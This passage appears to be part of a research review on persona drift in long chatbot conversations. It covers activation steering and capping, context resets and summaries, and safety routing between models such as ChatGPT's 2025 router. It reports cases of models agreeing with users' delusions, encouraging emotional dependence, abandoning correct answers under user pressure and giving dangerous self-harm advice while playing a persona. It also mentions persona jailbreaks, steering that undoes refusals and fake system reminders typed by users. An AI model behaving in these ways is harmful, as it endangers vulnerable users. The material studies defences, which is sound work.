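| CAA (a plain difference of averages) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE (the main direction of contrast) | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| A written instruction in the prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

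The effect of CAA and RepE steering lasted, with on-concept rates barely changing, but fluency collapsed and CAA's output fell into loops of repeated text. The written instruction kept the text perfectly fluent, but its effect faded. In long steered conversations, the model's language breaking down is therefore a greater risk than the model slipping back. Xenos and colleagues connect this breakdown to the way the software stores activations from earlier turns for reuse. Each new reply draws on activations that were already steered, and the steering is then applied again.

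The new method differs in how it builds its direction. A plain difference of averages picks up whatever else distinguishes the two sets of examples, such as topic or length. Xenos and colleagues filter the difference,

$$v = P(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{all}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is the average activation for the wanted concept, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all the concepts, and $P$ keeps only the directions in which the target examples vary more than the others do. When the team deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the unfiltered version lost 46% of its score and the filtered one lost 12%.

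This is relevant to the Assistant Axis, which is also a simple difference of averages. A ghost's replies differ from an assistant's in vocabulary and sentence rhythm as well as in character, so the axis presumably captures some of those differences in style too.

The comparison differs greatly from a drifting conversation. The model was small, the concepts were topics rather than character traits, and the follow-up questions were the same in every conversation. The researchers also tuned every method only on the first turn, which may have favoured settings too strong for the twentieth. They did not test capping or the selective methods of Herbster and colleagues, which intervene less and might hold up better. None of these studies tested steering in a conversation of a hundred turns.

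### Turning the steering on late

There is no direct test of turning steering on after a flag, so the best evidence comes from experiments on which parts of the conversation need steering. If a monitor flags turn 30, for example, the model has already processed turns 1 to 29 without steering. The simplest response is to steer only the new reply.

Herbster's team tried something similar, steering the reply's tokens but not the prompt's. This worked much less well, as these scores for Llama show (out of 100, at each method's best setting).

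| | Compassion, all text steered | Compassion, reply only | Honesty, all text steered | Honesty, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78 | 62 | 75 | 38 |
| To a target | 75 | 62 | 77 | 42 |
| Mirror | 71 | 62 | 62 | 42 |

Llama scored 25 for compassion and 24 for honesty with the bad system prompt and no steering, and 81 and 93 with a good prompt. Steering the reply alone therefore recovered about two thirds of the lost compassion but only about a quarter of the lost honesty. Recovery was probably incomplete because the model processed the bad instruction without steering, so the steering had to counteract the instruction's full effect on every word of the reply. A drifted conversation could have a similar effect, though it might be weaker than that of a direct order.

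*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophy paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind, reports two small experiments that give more reason for hope. Both used Qwen 3 32B and the AI-consciousness conversation from Lu's study. In the first, Beckmann and Butlin capped activations only on the tokens the model wrote, again from the start of the conversation, and left the user's messages alone. The model's scores stayed near the assistant end throughout, so steering the user's text was unnecessary in that conversation.

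The second experiment comes closest to a late correction. Beckmann and Butlin gave the model the whole drifted conversation, then shifted the stored activations from the assistant's past replies by about 15% along the axis, at layers 32 to 47. They left the words unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model answered every time that it was a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one answered every time that it was a language model. On 12 further questions, a judge's rating of how far the model had drifted fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

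So stored activations carry at least part of the drift from turn to turn, and correcting them can bring the model most of the way back. After a flag, the system could discard the stored activations and process the whole conversation again with capping on before writing the next reply. This would take one extra pass over the conversation and add a short delay. The procedure is a guess based on one conversation and one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. They also cite work by Ududec and colleagues in which a model that had taken on an "evil" character during a conversation was hard to bring back.

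### Reasoning models and side effects on safety

Many current assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lu tested capping the Assistant Axis only on models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Related experiments suggest that a model's reasoning needs steering as well as its answer.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a small reasoning model away from refusing requests. This is the opposite of a safety measure, but it shows how steering interacts with the model's written reasoning. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the reasoning was already written and held fixed, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. About half of this last effect remained when the researchers kept the steered reasoning but turned the steering off. If drift works the same way,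 a cap that acts only on the final answer would have to counteract reasoning written by the drifted character. The reward-hacking study applied its caps and floors to every reasoning token.

*TrustMI* (2026), which steers how far an assistant trusts its user, found that the effect persisted when the model wrote its reasoning unsteered, so the obstacle doesn't always arise. Reasoning also seemed to limit the damage to the model's abilities. Strong steering in one direction lowered scores on harmless tasks by 14.6 points without reasoning and by 5.0 points with it.

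Steering in the other direction made the model refuse fewer harmful tasks and carry them out better, a side effect that matters more here. Trust and safety were connected inside the model, and such connections are common. Herbster and colleagues cite a benchmark, SteeringSafety, on which steering one trait often shifted others. They also cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which steering for harmless purposes made models easier to jailbreak.

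The known safety effects of steering along the Assistant Axis are mostly good. Steering towards the assistant end made persona-based jailbreaks less successful and refusals slightly more common in some models. But persona-based jailbreaks are only one family of attacks, so a provider would need to repeat all its safety tests with a cap on before using it in live conversations.

### False alarms and steering that stays on

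A false alarm does little harm if the steering is gentle. A coding assistant's user would probably not notice that the model's activations were capped during a reply, so even a weak flag can justify capping them.

Fiction is the likely exception, because the axis score drops when a user asks for writing in a particular voice. Capping would then act on the replies where the user wants the model to sound unlike itself. None of Lu's four benchmarks measured creative writing or role-play. In a replayed jailbreak about insider trading, the capped model was still willing to play the broker but steered the conversation toward legal alternatives. A provider wants that when a user is really asking for help with a crime, but it could ruin a crime novel.

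Steering also added no measurable delay in Herbster's tests. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with the three steering methods. The tests covered one conversation at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once.

With overhead that low, a provider may not need to wait for a flag. Capping and selective steering check every token against their own thresholds, so they already combine a crude monitor with a response. Herbster and colleagues suggest leaving selective steering on as a safety net. That would avoid turning steering on partway through a conversation, which is untested, since the experiments that worked all had it on from the beginning. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, written reminders timed by a drift measurement kept a model no more stable overall than reminders on a fixed schedule. However, constant steering exposes every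 user to its side effects, and a monitor that reads the capped activations may no longer detect the drift.

### What steering can't reach

Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone running an open model on their own machines. A company that uses another firm's chatbot through an API normally doesn't, even if it has a good monitor. Ding and colleagues, who measured drift in 23 frontier models, countered it by adding text rather than steering.

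Each new model also needs its own direction, layers and thresholds. Herbster's best layers were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, while Lu's were well past the middle in both of their models. The serving software can matter too. When Lu's team moved a side experiment to vLLM, a faster library for running models, benchmark scores were 2% to 3% lower. They call bringing capping into production an open challenge and recommend repeating the work on frontier and reasoning models and with human users.

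The most basic limit is that a model can give a bad reply even in its assistant character. The best model that Huang and colleagues tested often broke a rule in its first reply, before it could drift. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the prompt told a model to play an activist who encourages self-harm as protest. Under fixed steering towards the assistant end, the model sounded like an assistant again and recommended seeking help, but only after giving the user the dangerous advice that "more drastic measures" are sometimes necessary.

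## Correcting, shortening or resetting the context

A company that can't change a model's activations can still change the text the model reads before its next reply. This works on a chatbot rented from another firm as well as on an open model. It also addresses a known cause of drift, the earlier conversation, which the model rereads on every turn.

### Four operations on the same text

Suppose a monitor flags turn 30 of a conversation. Before the model replies again, the system can do one of four things to the context:

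- add a corrective instruction, such as a note after the user's message reminding the model to stay honest and grounded;
- replace the earlier conversation with a summary;
- cut part of it, for example the assistant's own replies;
- start afresh, so that the model reads only its system prompt and the user's latest message.

A corrective instruction leaves all 29 earlier turns in the context, where they still influence the model's replies. If a dozen of the assistant's replies are in the wrong character, the model has to follow one sentence over a dozen examples. Resetting the context removes those examples, but also everything useful the user has said. Summarizing or shortening the context removes only part of it, so the effect depends on what remains.

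Many products already summarise long conversations, but they do it to save space. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the usual trigger as

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L_{\max},$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history, $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can read, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. Once the history reaches that length, a summary replaces it for all later replies. A provider could use the same machinery with a drift flag as the trigger. It would need a different kind of summary, though, since a faithful summary of a drifted conversation preserves the drift.

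Summaries also lose information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". *Lost in Context Compaction* is about side constraints, which are conditions that a user sets early and expects to hold throughout. In a personal chat, one might be "please don't give me calorie numbers, I'm recovering from an eating disorder".

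### Telling a model to disregard what it has read

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the four operations. It tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam, giving 14 pairs of model and dataset.

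For each question, Shnaidman fixed one wrong answer in advance. A scripted user then argued for it over several turns, starting with a mild suggestion and ending with flat insistence. One of the questions was whether toads are frogs. They are, but the user kept insisting that they are different species. After this pressure came one of the recovery operations, and then the question again. The main measure is

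$$\Delta = p_{\text{recovery}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

the probability the model gives the user's wrong answer $w$ after recovery, minus the probability it gives the same answer in a clean context. The subtraction matters because some wrong answers tempt a model even when nobody has argued for them.

| Operation | What the model still reads | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks it to ignore the earlier preference | Everything | 2 |
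| User admits the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 |
| System instruction warns about the pressure | Everything | 2 |
| Model has to check its own answer | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A summary without the user's advocacy | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | A rebuilt statement of the task | 12 |
| Truncation | Nothing from the pressure turns | 14 |
| Fresh context | The question alone | 14 |

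A pair counted as restored only if its average $\Delta$ was within 0.025 of zero, its accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the clean level, and it met three similar limits. These criteria were strict enough that some of the failures were near misses. On TruthfulQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.076 in a clean context, 0.933 under pressure and 0.113 after the user asked it to ignore the pressure. It failed the test even though the request reversed about 96% of the increase. On MMLU-Pro, the same request reversed only about 20% of the increase for Mistral-7B, whose probability rose from 0.091 to 0.915 and then fell to 0.750. Instructions can therefore help more than the "2 of 14" result suggests, but a provider can't rely on them.

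Removing only some of the pressure turns helped surprisingly little. Shnaidman took the five pairs with the largest gaps and removed the pressure turns in stages. The average $\Delta$ was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest turn, and 0.278 without the medium turns as well. It fell to 0.001 only when every pressure turn was gone. The mild suggestions alone preserved 60% of the effect, so deleting just the messages that set off a flag would probably leave most of the problem in place.

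The gap was 0.303 when a user argued for the wrong answer. It was smaller, between 0.046 and 0.165, when the wrong answer only appeared somewhere in the context. Neutral conversations of the same kind left a gap of −0.007, so length wasn't the cause.

All of this concerns factual pressure. Shnaidman didn't test emotional or delusional drift, and the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a conversation with a lonely person has no single right reply to return to or to measure $\Delta$ against. The histories also contained both the user's claims and the model's own mistaken answers, so the experiment can't show which caused the damage.

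### Advice about what to do next

A ninth operation in Shnaidman's study kept the whole history and added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% for an ordinary reset request, and the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. No live system could match this result, because the evidence came from the benchmark's own answer key. But it shows that a model can still answer correctly despite a bad history if the added text contains information it can use.

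*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard, a monitor that advises the chatbot without changing the conversation history. Every three turns, one component checks the user's messages for distress, another checks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where the conversation should go. A manager component condenses their output into brief guidance for the chatbot.

The researchers tested EmoGuard on two popular characters from Character.AI, a site for chatting with fictional personas: a domineering chief executive and a demon possessing a human host. GPT-4o played users with depression and filled in a standard depression questionnaire before and after each chat. Without EmoGuard, the score rose by a clinically significant 5 points or more in 9.4% of chats with the executive and 4.2% of chats with the demon. With EmoGuard, both figures were zero, and fewer users got worse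 at all.

Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Qiu's team chose these two settings because they had done badly in an earlier round, with rates of 29.2% and 8.3%. On the second run, the rates dropped by half or more before EmoGuard was switched on, so chance alone moves them a lot. The earlier round had 24 chats per setting, and if the later one was about the same size, 4.2% was a single chat. The test also covered only depression. In the earlier round, the simulated users' delusion scores rose in more than 90% of chats, and the researchers didn't report whether EmoGuard helped with that.

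The evidence on delusions comes from Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*. They built simulated users from the posts of Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or unreality, and had them talk to GPT-5 and to small Llama and Qwen models for 34 turns. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. When the prompt included the score of the user's latest message, scores fell over the conversation with all three models. Without this information, they rose. For GPT-5, including the score changed the slope of the scores from +0.021 to −0.019.

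This is close to what a provider would do with a live monitor, and it's encouraging that such a small addition worked. But the classifier was trained on posts labelled by forum, so its scores partly track topic, and a chatbot that changed the subject would appear to have reduced delusional language. Two annotators who read 100 of the conversations still mostly agreed with the scores, judging the direction of change as expected in 88% of cases.

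Added text worked well here but badly in Shnaidman's tests, partly because the studies measured success differently. Shnaidman required a return to clean behaviour, while Qiu and colleagues checked whether fewer users got worse, which a modest improvement in the replies could achieve. Timing probably mattered more. EmoGuard stepped in after three turns and the delusion score was present on every turn, so both acted before much bad history had built up. Shnaidman's instructions were added only once, after the conversation had drifted. The content also differed, as "ignore what I said" doesn't tell a model what to do instead.

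*Drift No More?* (2025) fits the explanation about timing. In task conversations, drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. But nobody seems to have tested a single piece of specific advice at turn 30 of an emotional conversation that has already gone wrong, and that is what a flag would usually call for.

Corrective instructions are already in live use. According to *System Prompts*, Anthropic's published standing instructions for the Claude app, the company may send Claude a reminder when a user's message triggers a classifier or some other condition is met. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 lists six reminders, including one for long conversations that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message. Claude is supposed to follow it if it's relevant and otherwise carry on normally, so a false alarm does little harm. Users can type fake reminders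 in the same place, so the prompt tells Claude to be wary of any such text that pushes it against its values. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how well the reminders work.

### Dropping the assistant's own replies

If the assistant's earlier replies carry the drift, the system could remove those and keep what the user said. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, built an automatic version. Its trigger is entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about each next word. For a reply of $n$ tokens, the average is

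$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$. If one token is nearly certain, the inner sum is close to zero. If many are about equally likely, it is large. ERGO resets the conversation when $\bar H$ rises from one turn to the next by more than a set threshold.

To reset the context, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one clear prompt. A copy of the model with no history answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from the new prompt and answer. The reset discards everything the assistant said before, along with any user details the rewrite left out.

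Khalid's team tested ERGO on tasks such as coding, database queries and school mathematics, giving the instructions a piece at a time. Compared with an ordinary conversation, average performance rose by 56.6% and best-case performance by 24.7%, while the spread between good and bad runs shrank by 35.3%. On database queries, GPT-4.1's score rose from 46% to 96%, above the 87% it scored with the full instructions in one message. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which counted a correct answer on any turn as a success and so gave the model several attempts per conversation.

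The timing of the resets mattered too. On database tasks with a small Llama model, ERGO gained 40 percentage points with 96 resets, while resetting after every fifth message gained 26 points with 44 resets. On another task, ERGO beat both fixed and random resets while resetting fewer times.

Rising entropy, ERGO's trigger, indicates confusion, but a companion chatbot may drift without being confused. It could have little uncertainty about its next word while telling a user they are a pioneer of machine consciousness. For such conversations, a provider would want to keep ERGO's reset but trigger it with a drift monitor.

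The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because the user's messages together contained everything needed for the answer and the assistant's replies could be dropped. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested messier, real conversations, mostly about work and study, using GPT-5 to compare replies written with the full history to replies written with less. Replacing each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full, and made new replies about 25% shorter. Removing the assistant's replies altogether lowered quality a little, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot, even though 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

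*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* shows that deleting the assistant's turns reduced success to 0% with every model when the assistant was using tools, because those turns held the only record of the tool results. A smaller version of the same problem occurs in ordinary chat when someone writes "make the second one shorter" and the reply containing the second one has been deleted.

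The method in that paper uses a separate model to infer what the user wants from the user's messages, then rebuilds the context around that. On hard coding problems, this raised success from 15.8% to 64.4%. When the separate model could also see the assistant's replies, it adopted the assistant's mistakes, and on two of three tasks the result was worse than doing nothing. Telling it to ignore those replies didn't solve the problem, so they had to be left out of its input. A summary of a conversation about a user's delusion should presumably come from a model that reads only the user's side, or at least not from the model that has been agreeing with the delusion.

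The best evidence for emotional conversations comes from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026). *When support becomes dependence* tested 12 scripted conversations on the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant Doubao in August 2026. Over four messages, each user went from ordinary requests for support to rejecting human company or handing the assistant a major life decision. In one condition, the chat ran normally. In the other, every message went into a new chat with the user's earlier messages but none of the assistant's replies.

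In the normal chats, 18.1% of the assistant's replies explicitly encouraged the user's dependence on it, for example by agreeing that it understood the user as nobody else could. That share fell to 9.7% when the earlier replies were left out of the context. By the fourth message, the shares were 36.1% with the earlier replies and 19.4% without them. Leaving them out also raised the share of replies that actively supported the user's ties to other people, from 63.2% to 73.6%.

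The samples are small, with 36 replies per condition at the fourth message. After correction for testing three outcomes, the gap between conditions widened reliably over the conversation only for the outcome about human support. The direction is what one would expect if an assistant's own warm replies draw it further in, and the study tested current products, which makes it more relevant than most. Still, nearly a fifth of the final replies encouraged dependence even without those earlier replies, so something in the user's messages was sometimes enough to prompt it.

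### When the user carries on in the same vein

A reset changes what the model has read, but the same user is still writing to it. That matters because, in a regression by Lu and colleagues, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the Assistant Axis. It explained only 10% of the change from the previous reply.

It would be easy to read the low figure as a sign that some force from earlier turns governs the change. It needn't be. Suppose the position depends only on the latest message $m_t$ plus unrelated noise, $s_t = f(m_t) + \varepsilon_t$, so that the model has no tendency to stay where it was. Then

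$$s_t - s_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Half of this comes from the previous turn, which the latest message doesn't describe. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain half as much of the change as of the position. If their effects had a correlation of 0.5, which seems reasonable within one conversation, it would explain only 9% to 16% of the change. So a figure of 10% is about what a model with no memory of its earlier position would produce.

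On this reading, clearing the history helps only until the user's next message. Someone who writes "they've wiped you, but I know you're still in there" is pressing the model about its inner life, a kind of message associated with low scores in Lu's data. The first reply after the reset could already be some way from the assistant's normal character. The user can also paste the old conversation back in.

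Lu and colleagues caution, however, that a user's message depends on the conversation so far. People ask an assistant what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out" because earlier replies invited that sort of question. A reset that produces one sober reply might therefore change what the user writes next, an effect the regression can't capture.

The finding also has to be reconciled with Shnaidman's, where the conversation history had a very large effect. The last message there was a plain exam question with no emotional pull, so the history could determine the answer, whereas users in Lu's therapy-like and philosophical conversations kept sending messages with a strong pull of their own. Resets would then work best when the user has moved on but the model hasn't, as when someone returns to ordinary questions after an hour of role-play. Even then, a reset isn't always needed. In the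 insider-trading role-play, Qwen had given in to every harmful request before plain how-to questions brought it back towards normal. Afterwards, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases with little earlier history and in 41.1% when another 350 messages came before. If shortening the context reversed that increase, it would prevent about a quarter of the failures in the longer conversations.

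### Warning signs that a reset erases

The main drawback of a reset is that it may remove evidence that someone is in danger. A person might mention that they've stopped sleeping, say an hour later that their family would be better off without them, and then ask how many of their tablets are safe to take. Without the first two messages, the question looks like one from a careful patient.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. They wrote eight five-message conversations in which suicide risk grew, and ran each through ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao in three formats. A conversation succeeded if the assistant directed the user to suitable real-world help no later than the last turn that three experts considered acceptable, and made no major safety error.

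| What the assistant read | Timely help |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message, as after a full reset | 10 of 24 |
| The ordinary chat, with its own replies | 12 of 24 |
| All the user's messages, none of its replies, and an instruction to consider everything | 21 of 24 |

A full reset did badly, but the ordinary chat was hardly better. The assistants could see the warning signs but often failed to act on them. Collecting the user's words without the assistant's replies nearly doubled the success rate.

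The best format removed the replies, added an instruction and put the messages side by side, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes. Its advantage over the ordinary chat was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT. The scripts also suited both kinds of reset better than real conversations would, because Liu and colleagues wrote every message to stand alone and avoided any that answered a question from the assistant. Real users do answer questions. If the assistant asks whether someone is thinking about suicide and the person types "yes", a system that keeps only the user's messages loses the most important exchange in the conversation, because the answer can't be understood without the question.

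The rebuilding method for task conversations can remove good information along with bad. When the researchers planted correct facts in the assistant's turns, most were lost in a reset. A provider shortening a troubled conversation therefore has to decide explicitly what to keep. It should probably keep anything the user has said about self-harm, medication, weapons or the people around them, in the user's own words, along with any question from the assistant needed to understand an answer.

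A false alarm does more harm when it triggers a reset than when it triggers a corrective instruction. A novelist whose chat is wrongly reset loses a hundred messages of work on plot and characters. Someone who has just described an assault may find that the assistant no longer has their account, and have to decide whether to repeat it. A weak flag can justify a corrective instruction, but wiping the history takes a much stronger flag, by the same weighing of harms and benefits used earlier for police calls. The user ought to be told when the history is wiped.

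### Safety summaries

A provider can also store the warning signs separately from the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI says they are not a general memory of the user. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

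OpenAI built the notes for danger that spreads across separate conversations, including a new chat started after an old one ends. They would work just as well for a reset, since the system could write the note before clearing the history. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses them that way.

In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvement for harm to others was 16%. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe replies to 83%, or from 20% to 28%. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

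OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistake in a note outlasts the conversation it came from. If the summariser mistakes a novelist's suicidal character for the novelist, ChatGPT may treat unrelated questions as signs of risk until the note expires, and the user has no obvious way of knowing why. The notes also don't currently cover some of the problems that lead providers to reset chats, such as when the assistant has spent weeks encouraging the delusion of a user who has never mentioned harming anyone.

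## Routing the conversation to another model

Routing keeps the conversation and changes which model writes the next reply. It doesn't require access to activations, so any company that can call two models can do it. It also works for either kind of flag, because a provider can replace a model that has drifted or move a user in danger to a model that handles such situations better. The best-documented case is the safety routing that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025.

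### OpenAI's system in September 2025

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model depending on the conversation. On 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon use the router for safety as well. When its system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would reply, whichever model the user had chosen. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* linked the plan to a series of deaths, including that of a 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI the week before.

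In late September, users noticed ChatGPT switching models before OpenAI said the switches had begun. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the router, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The test covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The router decided message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

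Suppose someone is chatting with GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of. They discuss a television series, then write that they can't see the point of going on, then ask for a pasta recipe. GPT-4o answers the first and third messages, and the safer model answers the second. All three replies appear in the same chat under the same name.

OpenAI hasn't published the threshold at which the router acts, or how often its flags are right.

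### Stronger models and safer models

A reasoning model is likely to do better here, partly because it can connect messages that are far apart before it replies. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the safety rules and has it reason about how they apply. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* mentions that GPT-5 was also trained to use safe completions, which means it refuses only the unsafe part of a request and helps with the rest. This matters for someone in distress, who might take a flat refusal as a rejection.

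Routing a drifted conversation to a reasoning model does not guarantee a better reply. The reasoning model receives the same history, and resistance to jailbreaks may not carry over to a lonely user who wants agreement.

A model that solves harder problems is also not necessarily safer. OpenAI's next step suggests that safety training mattered more than reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, the fast chat model, as good as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations. Because GPT-5 Instant replied sooner, OpenAI then began routing these conversations to it when the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model.

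The update improved safety but not factual accuracy. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on a set of mental-health cases rose from 27% to 93%. On a quiz of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. A provider that chose its routing target by general ability would have had no reason to prefer the updated model.

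### What OpenAI's comparisons measured

OpenAI published two sets of results for the updated GPT-5 later that October. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared its replies with those of GPT-4o, and an automated grader compared it with the August version of the same model on more than 1,000 conversations per topic. The last column below is derived from the grader's scores.

| Topic | Cut in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Acceptable replies, August → October GPT-5 (grader) | Cut in failures (grader) |
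|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | about 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | about 60% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | about 95% |

The clinicians' results are more useful for judging the router because it moved some GPT-4o users to GPT-5, but they show a smaller improvement. If GPT-4o had given undesired replies in half of the mental-health cases (an assumed figure), the updated GPT-5 would still have done so in about 30%. Neither set of results compares a chat model with a reasoning model, which was the switch OpenAI announced in September.

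The grader's figures probably overstate the difference between the two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which favors any newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If a tester collects only the conversations where the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

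Two self-harm tests that OpenAI was already using when the August model launched show a smaller improvement. Acceptable replies rose from 87% to 93% on one and from 81% to 89% on the other, so the update removed a little under half of the failures. That is still a substantial gain, and the clinicians' figures suggest a similar one.

OpenAI doesn't present any of these results as a test of switching models, and it doesn't say whether the earlier replies in the test conversations came from the model under test or from another one. The results suggest that the updated GPT-5 answers hard messages better than GPT-4o, but they don't show how well it does when it takes over a conversation that GPT-4o has already led astray.

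### What the new model inherits

After a switch, the new model normally reads all of the old model's replies. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested switches between models on multi-step tasks. The second model received the full visible conversation, but not the first model's hidden reasoning or any notice that another model had written the earlier replies. If ChatGPT works the same way, a safer model that takes over at turn 30 receives 29 turns in which it appears to have been agreeing that the user's family is plotting against them. The new model computes its own activations, so any drift stored in the old model's activations is gone, but the replies that drifted remain in the conversation.

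*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that, across ten pairings of models, a second model's replies shifted towards the first model's style when the conversation history contained the first model's replies. Most of the shift faded within one or two turns of the handoff, but some was still measurable at turn 12. When the second model restated the old replies in its own words, most of the lasting shift disappeared, at least for the models the researchers ran locally.

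This is a problem for a router that decides message by message, because the inherited style is strongest in the first reply after a handoff. If only one message is flagged, the safer model writes only that reply. The original model then resumes with a long drifted history that contains a single better reply. Keeping the safer model in place for several turns would give the inherited style time to fade. However, the study measured style, and nobody has shown that agreement with a delusion fades at the same speed.

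The direction of the switch also matters. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested agents that switched models between connected sessions. Weak models generally did better with a strong model's history than with their own, but strong models did worse with a weak model's history, even when the earlier work was equally correct. The paper recommends passing on the full history when moving to a weaker model and a summary when moving to a stronger one. Safety routing usually moves a conversation from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is the direction in which passing on the full history does harm.

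*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found smaller effects. It defines the effect of a switch from model $A$ to model $B$ as

$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \text{score}(A \text{ first, then } B) - \text{score}(B \text{ throughout}).$$

On questions about a passage of text, the worst switch, from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2, lowered the score by about 0.04. A switch from Gemini 3 to GPT-5-nano raised it by about as much, and switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference. This last result offers only limited reassurance about OpenAI's routing between its own models, because the passage stayed in the context and the second model could always check the first model's answers against it. A model that takes over a conversation about whether someone's neighbors are reading their mind has no such passage to check.

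*DelusionEval* comes closest to testing a handoff on troubled conversations. Its models continued real chats in which a chatbot had already been replying, often for hundreds of messages, so most of them were in effect taking over from another model. They more often failed to discourage self-harm when they read more of the old conversation, which suggests that switching to a fresh model is only a partial remedy. However, the extra messages came from the user as well as the chatbot, and the study had no condition in which the original model continued.

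When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Some of those conversations had presumably drifted. OpenAI could use its records to compare their replies just before and after that date, which would show how switching models affects a drifted conversation, but it has not published such a comparison.

### The dispute over silent switching

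Users objected to the September test almost immediately. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes people who were paying for a particular model but got answers from another, and who had no way to turn the feature off and little indication of when it was active. The Decoder reported complaints that the system was patronizing and failed to separate protections for children from restrictions on everyone.

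The most detailed complaint is *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a user who goes by Lex. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the technical data attached to each reply to identify the model. Some replies came from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. In one pair of messages, the normal model answered "Distil that last reply for me". When Lex made the same request but also called the reply amazing and addressed ChatGPT by a pet name, the safety model answered. Questions about the chatbot's persona also triggered the switch.

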